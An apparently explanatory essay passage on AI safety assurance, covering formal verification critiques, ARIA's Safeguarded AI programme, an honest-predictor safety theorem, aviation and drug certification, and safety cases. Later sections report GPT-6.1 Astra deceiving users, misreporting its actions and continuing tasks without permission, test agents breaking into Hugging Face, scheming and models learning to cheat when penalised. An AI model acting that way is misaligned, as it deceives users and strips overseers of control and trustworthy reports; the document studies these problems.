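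Developers often replace such a concept with a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually accompanies it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system must keep the average wait below 30 minutes. It could do so by turning away patients with complicated problems, and a proof that it always meets the requirement would still be correct. A verifier can't detect this problem because it checks the system only against the specification, which doesn't mention turning patients away.

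Learning the specification from people's choices doesn't fully solve this, because different preferences can explain the same choices. Someone who always takes the train instead of driving may fear accidents or dislike steering. The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about whether that person would want a driverless car. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that, for most kinds of data, no amount would remove this ambiguity.

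They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. The first point is fair, but it shows only that the difficulty is widespread. The second is more useful, because people often recognise a bad outcome they did not think to rule out. But this method would still miss outcomes that neither the people nor the AI thought of.

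### Objections from physics, biology and human behaviour

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are not achievable in the near term. Dickson says that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

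Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good defence against anyone who prefers testing, which also assumes that the future will resemble the tests. But the guarantee is still conditional on those assumptions. They also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. The attacker's picture of the world could also be a neural network that nobody can audit.

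Dickson considers biology too complex to model. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A simulation also needs accurate data about its starting state, and in 2024 Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one-millionth of a human brain.

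A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the actual proposals are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a machine needs a list of forbidden sequences, not a simulated body. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set bound, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues note that facts about human cells must come from data instead of physics, and they recommend cautious estimates, but don't explain how to make those estimates tight enough to be useful.

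Human behaviour raises a similar problem. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, when the user might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues would use nondeterminism here, as in the car example, so that the proof covers a set of possible human behaviours. This works for pedestrians because they can move only so fast, but readers can do almost anything with a text. A verifier that allowed for every possible use would have to reject nearly every useful answer.

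Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time. He accepts that it will help with proofs, but expects much less help with modelling and specification, on which human experts have already spent millions of hours. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with all three. So far, the clearest progress has been in writing code and proofs, which is consistent with Dickson's argument.

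Lastly, Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them, or how a user would know which chatbot is answering online. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, which would make it harder to swap in a different system. But the hardware would also need to be inspected, and a user of an online service can't do that.

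Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a position between the two. He likes formal verification and wants research on a range of approaches, but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim". Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a range, and Dickson supports verifying the code of AI systems and critical infrastructure. The dispute is therefore mainly about claims that extend beyond software.

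### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest funded attempt at guaranteed safe AI has moved toward software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. Dalrymple originally directed the programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use advanced AI in business- and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Doing so was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, another would develop specialised AI that could use them, and a third would apply the results.

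In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition to develop the specialised AI, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million reserved for this work to the tools.

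ARIA later also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had based the plan on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which it now considers false. The first-round projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by building open tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write verified software. It will begin with cybersecurity and move on to physical systems such as energy grids as the tools improve. Its 2026 funding call sought teams to build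 and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them.

ARIA cited the speed of AI progress and the politics of regulation as its reasons for changing course, not the failure of a world model, so the change doesn't prove Dickson right. But ARIA also gave up much of the work that would have tested his objections on physical systems, and it now concentrates on software, where he already expected formal verification to succeed.

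### Verifying what an AI writes

The new plan relies on verifying an AI's output, which can be far easier than verifying the AI itself. Nobody can prove much about a language model with billions of parameters. But the model can write a short program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a separate proof checker can confirm each step. A faulty proof fails the check, so it doesn't matter how the model found the proof or whether the model can be trusted. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code.

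A proof is also harder to game than a test, because it has to cover every case, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's interview.

The need for such checks is growing because AI can write code faster than people can review it. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, work that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, security experts mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood these attacks. Historically, the effort needed to prove software correct has grown too fast as the software gets larger, but AI might change this.

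The specification then becomes the weak point. Suppose an AI must write a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. This gap is easy to see for sorting, but gaps are much harder to see in the specification for a hospital's record system. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people find them by showing unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

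Sometimes a specification already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C to Rust, where the new program must behave like the old one. They also require the translation to be free of certain security flaws, since an exact copy would preserve the old program's mistakes.

Developers can sometimes replace a trained network with verified code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by a supporter of this approach, describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, which the researchers then proved correct for all numbers. The proof covers only the code, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the code instead of the network.

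Most of what people ask of a language model has no such specification. Nobody can write one for good medical advice, for example. Even provably correct software can do harm. A criminal could use such a program to encrypt every file on a victim's computer and demand a ransom. Proving that a program resists attack requires a description of that program and of what attackers can do, but proving that it can't harm any other system would require a description of every other system.

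### Would an honest predictor be safe?

Developers could train a world model from data where nobody can write one by hand. But a model capable enough to predict society might also learn to pursue its own goals and distort its predictions to achieve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that suitable training would make this very unlikely.

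The predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training moves this probability toward the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a fixed starting belief and a fixed set of data. A predictor is "honest" in this sense if its output is close to the posterior, so an honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are misleading.

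Most text enters the training data as a record that somebody made a claim. For example, the data would record that a forum user called a vaccine dangerous, not that the vaccine is dangerous. The predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop it from imitating people, including their goals and deceptions.

Training also must not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a bank will collapse, customers withdraw their money because of the forecast, and the bank collapses. If training rewarded that forecast for being right, it would favour predictions that make themselves come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore fix the data before training begins, so later events can enter only the data for a new training run.

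A separate program called a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the estimated increase reaches a set limit, the guardrail withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its answers over a whole deployment would raise the odds of the harm by more than an acceptable amount. Because the specified harms would take many errors or very large ones, a dangerous predictor would typically have to underestimate the risk repeatedly.

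The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

The definitions of $R$ and $C$ group all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the random starting point of training. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the share in every band is therefore at most $C\times R$, and so is the average over all bands. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

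The proof is short because the theorem assumes that training can't raise the share by more than a factor $C$. The theorem's practical value depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small, and Bengio and colleagues give only informal arguments for this. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail made 100 wrong judgments for each user. If a random predictor had an independent 1 percent chance of making each error, the chance of it making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

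The paper stresses that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If one misconception, such as mistaking emotional manipulation for support, caused all 10,000 errors, the chance could be as high as 1 percent.

For $C$, the argument is that nothing in training pushes toward dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. Emergent misalignment is a reason for caution, because models trained on insecure code gave hostile answers that nobody had rewarded. But those models had learned by imitating human text, which this design tries to avoid.

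Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate $C$ or $R$ in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not confirm the claim. The design is also incomplete, since the paper states what converting text into records must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing so.

The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computation, inputs designed to deceive the predictor, or agents built on top of it. It also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior's estimate, so a predictor that counts as safe could still cause harm if the data don't contain enough information to recognise a hazard. Even with a perfect predictor, safety depends on the further assumption that many answers that each pass the guardrail don't add up to an unacceptable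 risk.

People still have to specify the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. They hope to manage with an imperfect one, because their design uses the definition only in the guardrail and the analysis, never as a training target.

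## How theory and testing are combined in deployment decisions

Proofs, bounds and tests each support a limited claim, and someone still has to decide whether those claims justify releasing a model. Aviation and medicine have long faced similar decisions. Aircraft makers combine physical theory, prescribed design processes and tests. Drug regulators rely mainly on controlled trials and approve some drugs even though nobody knows how they work. AI developers now borrow from both fields, but their products often lack the features that make either approach work.

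### Aircraft: theory, process and tests

Engineers calculate the loads on a wing before anyone builds it, then test the wing. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the highest load its designers expect in service. In 2006, Airbus bent an A380 wing until it broke, at about 1.45 times that load. Airbus used the measurements to refine its calculations and added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement. The test was so informative because engineers could use theory to extend its results to every other wing of the same design and to loads they had not tested.

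Software has no equivalent of the theory of materials, so regulators look closely at how companies develop it. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, developers of the most critical programs must trace the code to written requirements and test every decision in it. They don't have to show by testing that the software fails no more than once in a billion hours, which would be impractical.

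*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) explains why such methods don't carry over to neural networks. An inspector can't compare a network's intermediate values with a requirement because the values have no stated meaning, and there are too many of them to check every combination. Passing a code coverage test would also reveal almost nothing about what a network has learned. The network performs much the same additions and multiplications for every input, so a handful of inputs could exercise every line of code.

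Even in aviation, the process depends on its assumptions. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds if an automatic function wrongly pushed the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, two crews failed to regain control of their aircraft, and 346 people died.

### Drugs: trials without a mechanism

A controlled trial makes up for missing theory by comparing groups of patients. Researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or an alternative, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. If one group does clearly better, the drug is probably the cause, even if researchers don't know how it works.

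The number of people exposed in drug trials grows in steps, typically from a few dozen volunteers to a few hundred patients and then to some thousands. Even the largest trials miss rare effects. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, the trial shows only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

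Trials can be enough to justify a release when four conditions hold:

- The product stays the same after the trial.
- The people who will use it resemble a defined group that took part in the trial.
- Exposure grows slowly enough for problems to come to light.
- People can reverse the harm, or at least stop it before it becomes too large.

An AI program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes met these conditions fairly well. In 2018 it became the first device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make such a screening decision without a doctor. Its makers had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care clinics. It detected about 87 percent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others. The program didn't change after the trial, and the FDA specified which patients and which camera it could be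 used with. The disease usually progresses slowly, so the next yearly screening may still help a patient whom the program missed.

General assistants are further from the conditions for drug approval. A company can freeze a model's parameters, but it rarely sells the same model for long. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had tested a successor. Further training can also change behaviour on subjects that the new data don't mention, as it did in the models that learned to write insecure code. An earlier trial may therefore not apply to the updated model. Since 2024, FDA guidance has let makers of AI devices agree with the agency in advance which changes they may make and how they will test them. This is practical for a change such as adapting to a new camera, but much less so for a general gain in ability.

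The population is also hard to define, because users may ask an assistant about anything and some try to make it fail. Gradual exposure is easier to arrange. A company can offer a model to its staff, then to a few customers, and then to everyone, although each stage has to last long enough for failures to appear.

Whether harm can be reversed depends partly on how a model is released. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between publishing a model's parameters and giving access only through the developer's own service. A developer can shut down its service, but it can't recall parameters that others have copied. It also can't undo a cyberattack that the model has already carried out. The victims of such an attack may never have used the model, whereas a drug mostly endangers patients who chose to take it.

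### Learned components in aircraft

In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a roadmap for AI. According to Valentin, it aimed to approve systems that assist or collaborate with people by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. EASA's answer to the missing link between requirements and code is learning assurance, a prescribed process for producing and checking a trained model:

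1. Engineers state the conditions in which the component will work, such as the types of runway, weather and light.
2. They show that their data cover those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data.
3. They train the model and provide evidence of generalization, meaning that it performs well enough on new inputs from the stated conditions. They also provide evidence of robustness, meaning that disturbances such as sensor noise don't change its output too much.
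4. They convert the model into software for the aircraft's hardware and check that it still has these properties.

In its guidance, EASA asks for quantified bounds on generalization. For a large network, an applicant would usually get a better bound from a fresh test set than from the training data. Engineers can prove robustness for small networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In a project reported in 2023, EASA and the aerospace company Collins studied formal verification for a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part.

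Valentin uses the example of a network that estimates from a camera image of a runway how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle. Its estimates shouldn't depend on the airport or the time of day. One proposed test leaves some combinations of conditions out of the training data and uses them for testing. With two airports and two times of day, for example, training might cover three of the four combinations. Good results on the fourth would suggest that the network had learned the geometry of runways instead of the look of particular scenes. In 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a study of a similar landing system, which evaluated the network's performance by measurement.

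The network doesn't have to be extremely reliable on its own. Suppose it makes a dangerous error on 1 in 10,000 landings, and a comparison with the satellite position misses 1 in 10,000 of those errors. If the failures are independent, a dangerous error goes undetected on 1 in 100 million landings. Engineers have physical reasons to expect the failures to be nearly independent here, since low sun can blind a camera but doesn't affect a satellite receiver. No comparable argument exists for two language models trained on much the same text.

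The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard for certifying such components since 2019, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. The first edition is limited to models that learn from labelled examples before installation and don't change in flight. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. Both efforts make certification feasible by excluding the least predictable systems.

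Surgeons' use of machine learning is similarly restricted. According to the National Academies report, surgical robots mostly use it for one part of a procedure, such as identifying organs, tracking instruments or predicting how long an operation will take, although researchers have automatically steered needles in a living pig. However, one of the report's findings calls machine learning in infrastructure "a major step forward", and the report predicts that such systems will help detect failures in American infrastructure, which civil engineers graded C− in 2021. Refusing to deploy a model therefore also has a downside. But the successes that the report cites, such as image recognition and drone racing, are average-case results, far from the reliability that safety-critical systems need. The report therefore proposes a research agenda, not a ready method of certification.

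### How a safety case is built

Safety engineers combine such different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The aviation and nuclear power industries also use them.

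A safety case has five parts.

1. The claim says what "acceptably safe" means for this system, ideally with a number.
2. The operating conditions limit the claim to a certain use and setting. Engineers also draw a system boundary, which separates what they are responsible for from the surroundings. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, warns that a boundary drawn too tightly leaves some risks to nobody, while one drawn too widely includes risks that the designers can't control.
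3. The argument divides the claim into smaller ones. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends first showing that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one. A subsystem might be a language model together with the classifier that checks its output.
4. The evidence supports each of the smaller claims with tests, proofs, measurements or operating records.
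5. The assumptions are whatever the argument needs but the evidence doesn't show. Engineers have to watch these during use and revise the case when one of them fails.

The table sketches a safety case for the eye-screening program and one for a general assistant, and shows where theory supports each part.

| Part | Eye-screening program | Support | General assistant | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
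| Claim | Detects at least 80 percent of patients with more than mild disease | Medical definition of the disease | Release keeps the risk of a catastrophe below a stated limit | No agreed way to measure the risk |
| Operating conditions | Adults with diabetes, one type of camera, trained staff | Clinics can check them | Any user and subject, often with software tools | The developer can restrict access but can't list the situations |
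| Argument | Accuracy in the trial carries over to similar clinics | Statistical theory | The model can't cause a catastrophe, or wouldn't | Partial theory for idealised cases |
| Evidence | Trial on 900 patients | Tests, with calculated uncertainty | Tests of ability and behaviour, partial study of internals | Mostly tests |
| Assumptions | New patients and images resemble those in the trial | Audits can test this | The model behaves in use as it did in testing | Tests only, and the model may recognise them |

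About 200 patients in the eye-screening trial had more than mild disease. With that many patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 82 to 91 percent. The claim of 80 percent is only two points below that interval, which leaves little margin for differences between the trial's clinics and others. Statistical theory justifies the interval and medical knowledge justifies yearly screening, but no step requires a theory of how the program works.

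For a general assistant, the simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. That argument stops working as models improve, and the developer then has to show that the model wouldn't cause one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes training a model through debates, in which copies of the model argue against each other before a judge. A false statement is risky in a debate because the opponent can expose it. The argument needs four claims:

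- The model has become good at debating. Tests can measure this.
- A model that is good at debating is mostly honest. Theorists have proved related results for idealised debates, in which both sides play optimally and a judge with little computing power can settle very hard questions. Real training may not produce optimal play.
- The model will not become much less honest in use. The proposal relies on continued training during deployment.
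- The use can tolerate some errors. This may be true of help with research and false of control over weapons.

The sketch presents these as open research problems, not as an argument that a developer could use today.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. If claim $i$ is true with probability $p_i$, the probability that all of them are true is at least

$$1-\sum_i (1-p_i)$$

If a conclusion depends on four claims and a developer is 95 percent sure of each, the developer can justify only 80 percent confidence in the conclusion without knowing how the possible errors are related. To justify 99 percent confidence, the developer would need to be 99.75 percent sure of each claim.

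A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety*, applies similar arithmetic to scheming, in which a model hides its own goals and pretends to share its developer's. The post gives perhaps a 15 percent chance of finding evidence favourable enough to lower the estimated probability of scheming to about 3 percent. Reducing existential risk from there to 0.25 percent would take further evidence about 13 times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much more evidence a high-assurance case would need even after favourable findings.

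A weak safety case can be worse than none if people trust it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and that the case had left about 40 percent of the identified hazards open. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that people who argue that an AI system is safe may likewise stop looking for reasons it might not be. It also quotes the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them drew his attention to faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

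### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI described that as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

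The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment. They start this early because models can now do harm before they are released. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The proposal includes a procedure for reviewing the safety case, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders from research and safety and to the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

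The written dissent addresses the complacency that undermined the Nimrod safety case, although all the reviewers with a veto work for the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Among other things, thezvi worries that the guidelines rely on listing risks, since a list omits any risk nobody thought of. The guidelines prescribe a process but lack an equivalent of the physical theory that lets an aircraft designer calculate how an aircraft will behave in untested conditions.

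OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has also proposed a common industry rule that would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability.

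OpenAI suggests defining these levels by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss in nats per token, so Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2. This makes some sense because developers can forecast loss before training, so they would know in advance if a run was going to cross a limit. But loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

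### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased

On the day OpenAI published its guidelines, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi quotes the newspaper's account of an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In internal tests, the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authorisation by continuing with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

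Trial-based evidence was enough here because OpenAI only had to compare two models, and it found the newer one worse. It didn't have to estimate how often the model would deceive real users. Evaluation awareness also makes a bad result more convincing than a good one, since a model that recognises a test would be expected to behave better in it. And releasing the model by mistake could have harmed users, while holding it back by mistake would have lost OpenAI some sales and time.

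The case is weaker evidence that tests would stop every dangerous model, because the faults were frequent enough to show up in testing and would have annoyed paying customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A fault that appeared once in a million conversations and harmed only outsiders would be harder to find, and the company would have less commercial reason to act on it.

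### Basic science first, or release and correct?

Long, a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, argued in November 2026 that it isn't clear how to apply safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether it would work. Anyone who tries immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. Long thinks these are the problems of agent foundations, a theoretical field that asks, for example, what it means for a system to have goals.

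The sketch for a general assistant supports this argument. The eye-screening program's boundary and operating conditions can be described in one sentence, but an agent that can write and run programs has no obvious boundary. If it starts another program on a rented computer, engineers must decide whether that program belongs to the system or to its surroundings. Long notes that safety engineers usually consider intended use, whereas an assistant's developer must expect deliberate misuse. The claim that a model "wouldn't" cause a catastrophe is about its goals, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

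But the argument doesn't extend to every learned system. Regulators could assess the eye-screening program without a theory of agents, and EASA is making progress by restricting what a component may do. OpenAI didn't need a theory of deception to see that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions more often than its predecessor. Engineering methods can give a developer good reasons to stop long before the science is complete, but it is harder to use them to justify deploying a general assistant.

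Others think that releasing models in stages and correcting the faults will be enough. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which disclaims any special knowledge of AI, compares recent incidents to test flights, which push a prototype to its limits to find out which safeguards it needs. It sees no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and says that every prominent incident involved models in training or testing. The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman takes a similar view in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate published by Shapira. Korman expects security failures to give people many chances to learn and, if necessary, to stop dangerous development. Shapira replies that nobody in particular seems to be in charge of stopping it.

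The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits this optimistic view, because OpenAI found the faults and no customer received the model. The comparison with test flights is less convincing. Engineers calculate how an aircraft should behave before they test it, and they approach its limits in small steps. The main risk falls on a crew that accepted it, whereas the attack on Hugging Face harmed a company that had no part in the test. Breakthrough Journal blames the attack on poor security and disabled safeguards, which ordinary engineering can fix, but the developer had evidently misjudged what its agents would do.

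Correction can also come too late, as it did with the 737 MAX. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed within five months of the first. This happened even though investigators had a flight recorder and a mechanism they could understand.

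Correcting an AI model may not work. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, argues that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and that developers can't yet count on any of the proposed remedies. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. If one of them passes the tests that its predecessor failed, the extra training has made it either more honest or better at passing tests. To tell which, OpenAI would need new tests that weren't used in the correction, or a reliable way to examine the model's internal mechanism.
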